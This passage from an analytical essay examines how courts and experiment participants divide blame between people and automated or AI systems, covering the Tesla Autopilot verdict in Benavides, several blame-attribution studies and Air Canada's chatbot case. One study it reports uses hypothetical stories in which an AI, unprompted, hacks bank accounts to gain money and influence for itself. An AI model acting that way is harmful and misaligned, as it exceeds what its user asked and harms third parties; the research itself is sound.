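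Their objection exposes a gap in the test that both rules use. Horizon was malfunctioning when it recorded one pouch four times, and an engineer with the right records could show that. A face-matching system that gives the wrong person a high score may be working as intended, because its developers built it to make estimates and expected some of them to be wrong. A defendant could therefore prove that the match was false without proving that the computer was faulty. The court would need to know how often the system makes such mistakes, and on what kinds of faces.

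## Dividing fault between a driver and a driver-assistance system: Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned two-thirds of the fault for a death to a driver and one-third to Tesla. The driver was looking for his phone at the time, and a computer was steering the car. The car may have been working much as Tesla designed it, so the jury had to judge the design.

The car was running Autopilot, a set of features that includes cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes such systems as Level 2, meaning the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to brake or steer.

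### The crash on Card Sound Road

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides accepted. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane country road a few miles from his home in Key Largo. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering itself. The dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake.

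Just over a minute later, McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, or about 150 feet at that speed, and displayed a visual alert with no explanation.

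McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before he reached it. He knew that Autopilot did not stop for signs but testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver isn't paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot back on. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have triggered a second.

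### What each side blamed

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee had settled with them separately, so he was not a defendant. According to the law firm WSHB, the court dismissed some claims before the trial, including one that the car had a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs could still argue that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

The plaintiffs identified three defects, which Tesla (2025) lists in its motion to overturn the verdict. Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road, although the owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. It checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but no camera monitored his eyes. It braked automatically only for obstacles in the car's path. The plaintiffs also blamed the name "Autopilot" and the promises of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, for making drivers trust the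 system too much, though there was no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's statements.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road, after repeated warnings. Tesla said no car in 2019 would have saved him from the consequences.

That is a good answer to the complaint about braking. It is weaker against the complaint about location, because if the car had refused to run Autosteer on that road, McGee would have had to steer and might have been less willing to look down. But that uncertainty was also a problem for the plaintiffs. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. The District Court records that the plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot. Another of their experts, Mary Cummings, accepted that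 it would be "speculative" to say otherwise.

### How 33% became $243 million

The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It first set the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm, at $129 million. Tesla owed only its share of the fault:

**Tesla's compensatory damages = 33% × total compensatory damages**

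The Expert Institute, which covers litigation, gives the totals for each side of the case, and the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla* gives the amounts Tesla has to pay.

| | Total | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
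| **Total** | **$329 million** | **$242.57 million** |

Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so the jury did not divide them. Tesla was therefore assigned a third of the fault but almost three-quarters of the total damages. McGee's share of the compensatory damages would have been about $86 million, but the plaintiffs could collect from him only what he had agreed to pay in the settlement.

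Tesla's liability also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault could not recover damages, so Tesla could have owed nothing under the same division of fault if McGee had been injured instead.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside. She concluded that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). CarComplaints reports that she also thought the manual's statements about Autopilot were more like instructions than warnings. This seems to conflict with the manual's Autosteer passage, which is labeled "Warning" and mentions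 injury and death, though she may have had other passages in mind.

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). On 9 July 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), lists the appeal as pending and the July briefs as the latest development, so the court does not seem to have ruled.

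Florida has two tests for a defective design: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three trade associations argue that Tesla passes both, because none of the three missing features was customary in 2019 and ordinary drivers would not have expected them. Some could also have caused harm, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

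The plaintiffs answered the point about custom by citing the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order repairs. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. It sent the recommendations to six companies, and Tesla did not respond, according to the District Court.

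Ordinary consumers' expectations are harder to establish. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That is too few to represent the ordinary consumer, which helps Tesla. But a carmaker that knows 7% of drivers have such a dangerous misunderstanding can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee the resulting misuse.

Tesla also wants a new trial on the grounds that jurors heard about Musk's forecasts, other crashes and the company's handling of the crash data. In August 2025 Tesla could still point out that the judge had found no bad faith in its handling of the data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not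 exist. Like Fujitsu with its fault records, Tesla held the evidence while it was itself under suspicion.

The punitive damages may be easier to overturn than the finding of fault. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of misconduct comparable to manslaughter, and in 2025 a state appeal court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. The plaintiffs' lawyer in *Benavides*, Adam Boumel, says Tesla put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". The plaintiffs could also point out that Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse without significantly restricting his access to Autopilot.

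If the appeal court allows punitive damages, it may still reduce them. Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla proposes applying the cap to its $42.57 million share of those damages, which would limit punitive damages to $127.7 million and the total to $170.3 million. Applying it to the full $129 million would raise the limit to $387 million, and the punitive award would stand. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $85.1 million.

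The foundation also argues that a carmaker should not pay punitive damages when someone else bears most of the fault. If the court accepted this, a jury that blamed the driver too heavily would both reduce the carmaker's share of the compensatory damages and rule out punitive damages.

### Experiments on shared control

Some evidence suggests that people do blame drivers too heavily. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the first study, each car had a main driver and a backup driver meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility on scales from 0 to 100.

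In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian. In the first study (786 participants), the driver who made the mistake scored 64 points higher than the one who didn't. In the second (382 participants), the difference was 58 points. Whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In other versions, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Here the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in both studies. The gap arose because the machine's score fell when it shared the car with a human:

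| Who controlled the car | Machine's score, first study | Machine's score, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| Machine driving, human as backup | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human driving, machine as backup | 53.4 | 48.5 |

In the first study, the all-machine car had a machine in each role, so the machine's failure was identical in all three rows. Only its partner had changed. (The all-machine car in the second study had a single driver.)

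The size of the effect is uncertain. The gap between human and machine was 10.7 points in the fourth study but only 2.6 in the fifth, which was the largest, with 2,000 participants. The scores in the table also average blame with causal responsibility, and ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, so we can't tell from them whether participants thought the machine had contributed less to the death or had behaved less badly.

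Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* examines how people assign fault when a machine hands control to a person shortly before an accident. Jury-eligible participants judged such cases, including one with a partly automated car. They put most of the fault on the person, even when the person had so little chance of coping that they probably could not have met any reasonable standard of care. Avery calls this "fumble bias". When one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally.

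The bias appeared whether Avery asked about blame, cause or legal liability. Participants also found more fault with the party they thought more capable of moral judgment, which may explain why they found less fault with the machine. Teaching people about handovers seemed to reduce the bias somewhat, so jury instructions might help.

### Does the verdict fit the experiments?

The verdict fits Awad and colleagues' main finding, since both McGee and the car failed and McGee got more of the fault. If the scores from their first study are converted into shares, a human backup gets about 56% and the machine 44%. The Miami jury gave McGee 67%. The comparison is rough because participants could give both drivers high scores, but a jury's shares must add up to 100%.

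But an unbiased jury could also have assigned McGee 67% of the fault. The human backup in the experiments only failed to act, while McGee was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road and had received dozens of warnings over three months. The punitive damages suggest the jury was not lenient towards Tesla, though the jurors may have been reacting to the company's marketing and its treatment of the evidence rather than to the car.

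Fumble bias does not fit the facts well. Autopilot did shut off too late for McGee to do much, but his job was to watch the road throughout, and he could have seen the junction long before then. Avery's participants, by contrast, judged people who may have had no fair chance to prevent the accident.

An earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash is no easier to interpret. The jury put no blame on Tesla, but Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver had been drinking. To test whether bias affected the Miami verdict, a researcher could give mock jurors the same evidence but replace Autopilot with a human co-driver who saw the Tahoe and did nothing. If they gave the co-driver half the fault, that would suggest the real jury had assigned Autopilot less fault than it would have assigned a person.

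### Was it a mistake to blame McGee?

McGee looked away from the road, so blaming him for that is not misattribution. He had a duty to watch, could have done so, and knew that the car would not stop for signs. He is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he had far more control than the operators that term describes.

Blaming McGee for Tesla's design choices as well would be misattribution. The design could have been a cause of the crash alongside his negligence, and his 23 strikeouts are the best evidence that it was. In 2023 Tesla recalled its cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. Cummings testified that the updated software would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot before the day of the crash. That testimony relies on his record, so it requires less guesswork about his state of mind than the claim that he looked down because he trusted the car.

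Even if McGee had been suspended from Autopilot, he could have dropped his phone while steering for himself. If he would have crashed anyway, Tesla's defects did not cause the death, and the jury made the opposite error by giving the company a third of the fault for what a person did. Nobody can know what would have happened that evening without Autopilot, so Tesla's correct share may be much higher or lower than 33%.

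### Juries, crash reports and recalls

Awad and colleagues warn that leaving juries to set standards for cars with shared control "could fail to properly regulate the safety of those vehicles", and suggest that federal rules may work better.

The share of damages a manufacturer expects to pay can determine whether it makes a safety improvement. Suppose a design change costs $60 million and would prevent one crash that does $129 million of harm. The change is worth making, but a manufacturer that expects to pay 33% of the damages would save only $42.57 million and so lose money on it. If it expected to pay half, it would save $64.5 million, more than the change costs. Punitive damages can make up for a share that is too low, but they can also be too large. Tesla argues that large awards will lead manufacturers to abandon features that save lives. That is a real risk if the features prevent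 more deaths than they cause.

Juries can influence designs only if cases reach them, and a settlement can compensate a family without revealing what went wrong. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a September 2026 settlement over a California crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, and according to the report, Tesla usually settles such cases shortly before trial.

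Regulators can also use crash reports and recalls to correct a faulty design without dividing the fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, found that drivers in Autopilot crashes were not sufficiently engaged and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep them engaged. A jury might weigh these findings against each other, but NHTSA treated the drivers' inattention as evidence that the monitoring did not work.

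McGee's strikeouts could have served the same purpose before anyone was hurt. Each one showed that he had stopped paying attention, and when he restarted Autopilot minutes later, he showed that the penalty was too easy to evade. Tesla's system logged all 23 automatically, but the diagnosis step of the correction loop was missing. The reports could also be evidence of a problem with the system that was supposed to keep him attentive.

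In 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes if a driver-assistance system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a manufacturer could leave out a crash like McGee's, in which Autopilot shut off at the last moment.

This process is slow, though. The NTSB made its recommendations after a crash in 2016, and the recall came in 2023, four years after Benavides died. Even then, Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had gone far enough, and told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes since the recall.

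Investigators can also establish that the machine was not at fault. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without that finding, engineers might have looked for a fault that did not exist.

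A Florida bill that would have limited manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that NHTSA's investigation of how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, which covers 3.2 million Teslas, has moved to an engineering analysis, the stage before the agency can seek a recall. Full Self-Driving is Tesla's more advanced system, but it also requires a driver to supervise it.

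## Experiments on blame when a person and an AI work together

Jurors judge a single crash with all its particulars, but experimenters can show two groups the same mishap with one detail changed, such as whether a person's partner was a human or an AI, and compare whom each group blames. The results seem to conflict. The presence of an AI reduced the blame on a person in one experiment and increased it in another, and in a third the AI got most of the blame. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared and which answers they let participants give.

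### A chat that failed

Hohenstein and Jung, who reversed Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, had 113 university students chat with a stranger on a phone messaging app. Some used WhatsApp, and the rest used Google Allo, a since-discontinued app that suggested AI-written replies the user could send with one tap. After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat.

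The stranger worked for the researchers and followed a script. In some chats this partner went along with the student's choices, and in others the partner objected until time ran out. The partner never used Allo's suggestions. Afterwards the students divided 100% of the responsibility for the outcome, and those on Allo could give some of it to the AI. Hohenstein and Jung dropped 15 chats in which the partner's wording was unusual and analysed the other 98. In the failed chats, the average shares were these:

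| Who was responsible? | WhatsApp | Allo |
|---|---|---|
| The partner | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| The student | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| The AI | Not an option | 15.8% |

The AI's figure is the remainder of the 100%. A few students account for much of it, since the average falls to 7.5% when the highest and lowest fifths of the answers are excluded. When the pair reached agreement, students assigned about 48% to the partner on both apps and almost nothing to the AI.

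The partner had been told to refuse any agreement, so the AI can't have changed the outcome, and any blame it received was misplaced. The students may also have been wrong about who wrote the partner's messages. The partner's scripted lines, such as "Nope!" and "I don't get it", came from automatic replies that the researchers had collected for an earlier study. A student who had just seen Allo offer similar replies could reasonably suspect that the partner was tapping suggested replies. Hohenstein and Jung did not ask the students about this. They suggest instead that people treat an AI as an agent in its own right when a conversation goes wrong.

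Each group whose chats failed had only 24 students, so a few extreme answers could shift the averages a lot. The form is a bigger problem because it listed "AI" only for the Allo students. People who are offered a third name will sometimes choose it, and students on WhatsApp who blamed the app had no way to record that.

Students on Allo trusted their partner more, whether the chat had failed or succeeded. This result doesn't depend on the form, because trust was measured on a separate scale. Hohenstein and Jung suspect that the cheerful tone of the suggested replies influenced the students. If so, the students may have put less blame on the partner because they liked the partner more, and assigned the rest to the AI.

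### An error at a bank

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues ran four online studies with 1,801 people for *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. Participants read about a team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications. The team consisted of a human employee and either a human colleague or an AI system, and in some versions participants imagined being the employee. An internal investigation had found the team responsible, but nothing in the story indicated which member had made the mistake.

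They then divided the responsibility between the two members by moving a slider. The table shows the employee's share out of 100.

| Study | Error | Employee | With a colleague | With an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Falsified financial details | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
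| 3 | Loans too large to repay | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Discrimination | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

The paper also gives the 64.6 as 65.6, which would make the largest difference 14 points, but the lower figure fits its other calculations.

Participants accepted more blame when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human, which is surprising because people usually shift blame away from themselves. In the first study, they still put slightly more than half of the blame on the AI. They also disagreed far more about an AI's share of the blame than about a human colleague's. In the story about falsified details, the answers were twice as spread out when the teammate was an AI. When both teammates were human, most participants split the blame almost evenly.

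### Perceived autonomy as the explanation

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as having little freedom to choose, or "perceived autonomy", because it works within limits that others set. The human, who could have questioned or overruled it, then looks like the one who made the decision.

In the second study, participants also rated which teammate was more autonomous. The employee scored 17.6 points higher beside an AI than beside a colleague, and each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 extra points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that autonomy can explain:

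**Effect through perceived autonomy = 17.6 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 points**

The whole effect in that study was 12.2 points, so autonomy accounts for a little under half of it.

Nyilasy and colleagues also tested two rival explanations. The first was that employees claim responsibility to seem important when they feel that AI threatens their worth. But participants paired with an AI felt no more threatened than the others, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people excuse an AI because it has no mind. Participants rated the AI as much less capable of things like telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

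The evidence for autonomy is weaker than the calculation makes it look. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have called the employee independent to justify the blame they had just given. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, which would have meant publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. That leaves more room to choose an analysis that supports the hypothesis, although a chance result is unlikely to appear in all four studies.

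The slider may also have produced some of the effect, because it left out the bank's managers and the company that supplied the AI. Someone who thought that a machine can't be responsible, and that its supplier should answer for it, could blame only the employee.

### Who chose to break the law

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied the AI's autonomy. Participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully.

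In the first experiment, Brown only asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to do it by hacking. Blame averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown. In a later experiment, one group read that Brown had told the AI to break into the accounts. Their blame averaged 47 for the AI and 87 for Brown.

Another group read that Brown had asked for nothing. He had told the AI about his political ambitions and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. Blame was 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown, almost the same as when he had asked for money in the same experiment (74 and 50). If blame followed autonomy, the AI should have received more and Brown less. Participants may have cared only about who chose the crime, not who chose the goal behind it. That would explain the AI's score, but it is less clear why Brown still received 49.

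Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Combining the two experiments shows how much blame a human and an AI received for doing the same thing:

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money quickly | 50 | 26 |
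| Chose to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI in every row. The exact gaps mean little, because the columns come from separately recruited groups and an AI that wants money for its own political campaign is a stranger character than a man who does. But the gaps are large and all in the same direction. An AI that chooses to rob a bank gets more blame than the user who gave it a vague request, but less than a person would get for the same choice.

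### What happens when a story mentions the developer

In a fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. When the AI chose to hack the bank in the story, the developer had failed to run adequate safety tests. The developer received 82 points of blame. The AI received 68, which was not reliably lower than the 74 it received without a developer in the story. Brown's score fell from 50 to 36.

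The drop in Brown's blame was only just statistically significant, but the new story also made him look worse, because it said he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. When Brown had ordered the hacking himself, the developer's presence did not reduce his blame, which stayed at about 87.

Participants were thus quick to blame a developer once they were told what it had done wrong. The loan studies could not have detected this blame. A company whose incident form offers only "staff error" and "system error" would also miss it, even though the developer is often the one who can repair the fault.

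A fifth experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, the blame assigned to Brown fell to 28, although he had done nothing different. People seem to spread blame over everything a description names, even when their ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. This supports the suspicion that students on Allo blamed the AI partly because it was on the list.

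### Fitting the results together

Hohenstein and Jung added an AI to a pair of people, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues replaced one of the people with an AI. Both results make sense if people hold an AI partly responsible, but less than they would a human in its place.

Suppose people divide blame for an unexplained error by giving each human a weight of 1 and an AI a weight of 0.54. Two employees working together get 50% each. If an AI replaces one of them, the remaining employee's share rises to 1 ÷ 1.54, or 65%, about the same as in the second loan study. If an AI joins both employees instead, each employee's share falls to 1 ÷ 2.54, or 39%. The weight of 0.54 was chosen to fit the loan study, and a real one would vary with the task.

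In Carro and Lagnado's stories, investigators had also confirmed who chose the crime, and participants mostly blamed that party. In the loan stories, nobody knew who had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on their assumptions about who is usually in charge.

How researchers ask the question also matters, as an experiment with real money shows. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) first had people choose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a charity got 40. Before choosing, some read advice, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4, that recommended one of the options. Then 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

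The evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points on people who had been selfish without any advice, and about 4.3 on those who had followed selfish advice. The average was about the same whether the advice came from a person (4.35) or an AI (4.33). But when the evaluators used a slider to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, they assigned 64% to selfish people who had followed an AI and 62% to those who had followed a person. The gap is small, but it is in the same direction as in the loan studies.

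Leib and colleagues preregistered the analysis of punishment but not that of responsibility. They suggest that evaluators may not have wanted to pay for extra punishment, or that the slider drew attention to the adviser while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker. Either way, if the study had asked only one of the questions, its conclusion about whether the source of advice matters would have depended on which one.

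Some of the findings conflict. Autonomy can't fully explain blame if people blame an AI no more for choosing its own goal than for choosing only the means. Adding a human developer did not reliably reduce the blame on the AI, yet in the driving experiments by Awad and colleagues, a machine's score fell when it shared the car with a human. Carro and Lagnado also list earlier studies in which blame varied with the setting. People blamed self-driving vehicles more than humans, blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision on a farm, and judged the two about equally in health care. Researchers asked the questions in different ways across these studies, so it isn't clear whether the setting or the method made the difference.

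### Credit for good work and blame for bad

Someone who uses AI can lose credit for good work without escaping blame for bad work. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in four countries. Participants read about Robin, who published a blog post after skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post unaided, with a standard chatbot, or with a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

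The table shows how the ratings changed compared with writing unaided. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | **−18.5** | −4.2 | **+11.4** | **+13.2** |
| United States | **−24.7** | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | **−11.8** | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

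In Britain and the United States, personalisation restored about three-quarters of the lost credit. In China it restored less than half, and that effect could be due to chance. A programming error spoiled the data on unaided writing in Singapore, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

Using AI did not reliably reduce the blame on Robin anywhere. British participants blamed Robin more for using it, a result that Earp and colleagues had not predicted and could not explain. Chinese participants blamed Robin about five points more for using a personalised model than a standard one, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for factors such as participants' experience with chatbots.

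Earp and colleagues argue that credit depends on effort, skill and creativity, which a standard chatbot largely replaces, while carelessness alone is enough for blame. As one American participant put it, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Writers regain some credit when the model is personalised, because it draws on their earlier work.

However, Robin was careless in every version of the story, so the experiment can't show how people would judge someone who checked the post thoroughly and missed an error. Unlike Henry Brown, Robin also had the last chance to stop the harm, which may be why people blamed Brown much less when the AI chose the crime.

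The asymmetry gives writers a reason to hide their use of AI, even if an AI label doesn't change how readers rate the text. A writer who admits to using AI gets less credit for a good post but just as much blame for a bad one. If the writer doesn't disclose it and the model has invented a fact, readers will complain about the writer's research, and the model's developer may never hear of the error.

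### Describing an AI as a tool or an artist

Credit can also go to the wrong human. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) begins with a portrait that Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. Christie's said an AI had created it. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected, printed and marketed the image, and kept all the money. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist whose published code Obvious apparently reused with few changes, got nothing. The researchers who had invented the type of model also got nothing.

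Epstein and colleagues had participants read about a similar artwork. Some read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others that the AI was itself an artist. People who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created its learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They also gave the technologist a larger share and the artist a smaller one when dividing $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans involved.

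In MIT Sloan's *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020), Epstein warns that humanising AI "can reduce and shift the accountability among humans". The experiment shows more clearly that accountability shifts than that it shrinks, since the technologist's responsibility rose. In the researchers' first study, people who already saw the AI as more humanlike also held the technologist more responsible, and they did not hold the artist less responsible.

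This shift could even help the correction loop, because the technologist can change the algorithm. But it would also protect from blame an artist who carelessly used a tool that worked properly.

### Do creative workers underestimate AI?

People can also misjudge their own share of the work. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues analysed 125 interviews, published by Anthropic, with writers, photographers and other creative professionals. Some interviewees described handing much of a project to AI and then insisted that they made all the decisions. The researchers suspected that most such professionals underestimate what AI contributes.

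Vintar and colleagues asked nine creative professionals to read the interviews, without the part about who was in charge, and estimate the AI's share. On average, the experts credited the AI with 32% of the ideas and 24% of the authorship, and the humans with the rest. The interviewees had not given percentages to compare with these estimates. Only one expert judged each field, and none of them saw the works. Vintar and colleagues say that their results support the hypothesis only weakly.

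They also counted phrases that pointed to human or AI agency, and treated "I use AI" as a sign of AI agency. Such phrases were most common when the interviewer had asked how AI fitted into the creative process, and rarer when the question was who was driving the decisions. The questions alone could have produced that pattern.

One photographer had used Photoshop's AI to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. The expert credited the AI with 90% of both the ideas and the authorship, while the photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time. The AI produced the new parts of the picture, so its share of the authorship is easy to defend. But the tape and the heart were the client's idea, which neither the expert nor the photographer seems to have taken into account.

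### From invented scenarios to real incidents

Bias in assigning blame can be easier to detect in an invented scenario than in a real case. The jury in *Benavides* may have had good reasons for giving McGee 67% of the fault, but in the loan studies no fact pointed to the employee. Still, a bank that pairs an employee with an AI often expects the employee to check the AI's work, and a participant who knows this could sensibly put a little more than half of the responsibility on the employee. The studies can't separate that reasoning from prejudice, so Nyilasy and colleagues go too far in concluding that participants should have split the responsibility evenly.

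Most of the scenarios also skip the stage of working out what went wrong, when many of the worst errors happen. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments read that an investigation had already established what the AI did. The subpostmasters had no such finding, and most of the Facebook users in Eslami and colleagues' study did not know that an algorithm was involved. Of the experiments on blame, only the lifeboat chats left people to work out what had gone wrong, and some of them blamed an AI that had done nothing.

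For the same reason, none of these figures can be used for m, the share of reported faults that people wrongly blame on a person, in the correction loop formula. A participant who gives an employee 65% of the responsibility has not misdiagnosed the fault 65% of the time. The sizes of the effects also depend heavily on the form, so their direction is more likely than their size to carry over to a real workplace.

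Unlike the participants, real investigators can look at records and question witnesses, which should make them more accurate. But they may work for an organisation that would rather blame an employee than its software, as the Post Office's investigators did. Students and online volunteers who spend a few minutes on a story have no such stake in the answer.

A more direct test would give bank auditors or hospital managers a realistic incident file and change only whether the employee's teammate was a person or an AI. Researchers could then record what the participants did next, such as asking for the system's logs, retraining the employee or contacting the supplier. Nyilasy and colleagues call for studies of this kind of behaviour, including whether people report errors. An auditor who put most of the blame on the employee might still send the logs to the supplier, who could then fix the fault.

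## Organisations that choose whom to blame: chatbots, a cloud outage and layoffs

Unlike the participants in the blame experiments, an organisation that explains its own failure or layoffs usually gains from the explanation, and it often controls the records that could prove it wrong. Some organisations blame a person, and others blame a machine, much as politicians sometimes call real footage fake. The organisation's interest is a reason to check its account, but a convenient explanation can still be true.

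### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because a relative has died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused the refund because its rules did not allow claims after the trip. According to Business Law Today, Air Canada eventually admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the page with the correct rules, and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

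Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In its 2024 decision, which the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) quotes at length, the tribunal replied that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Business Law Today presents that phrase as the airline's argument, but it was the tribunal's description of what the argument implied.

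If Air Canada's defence worked for a chatbot, it would also work for a call-centre employee who quoted the wrong refund rule, and no airline could be held to anything its staff told a customer. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Mondaq reports a total award of $812.02.

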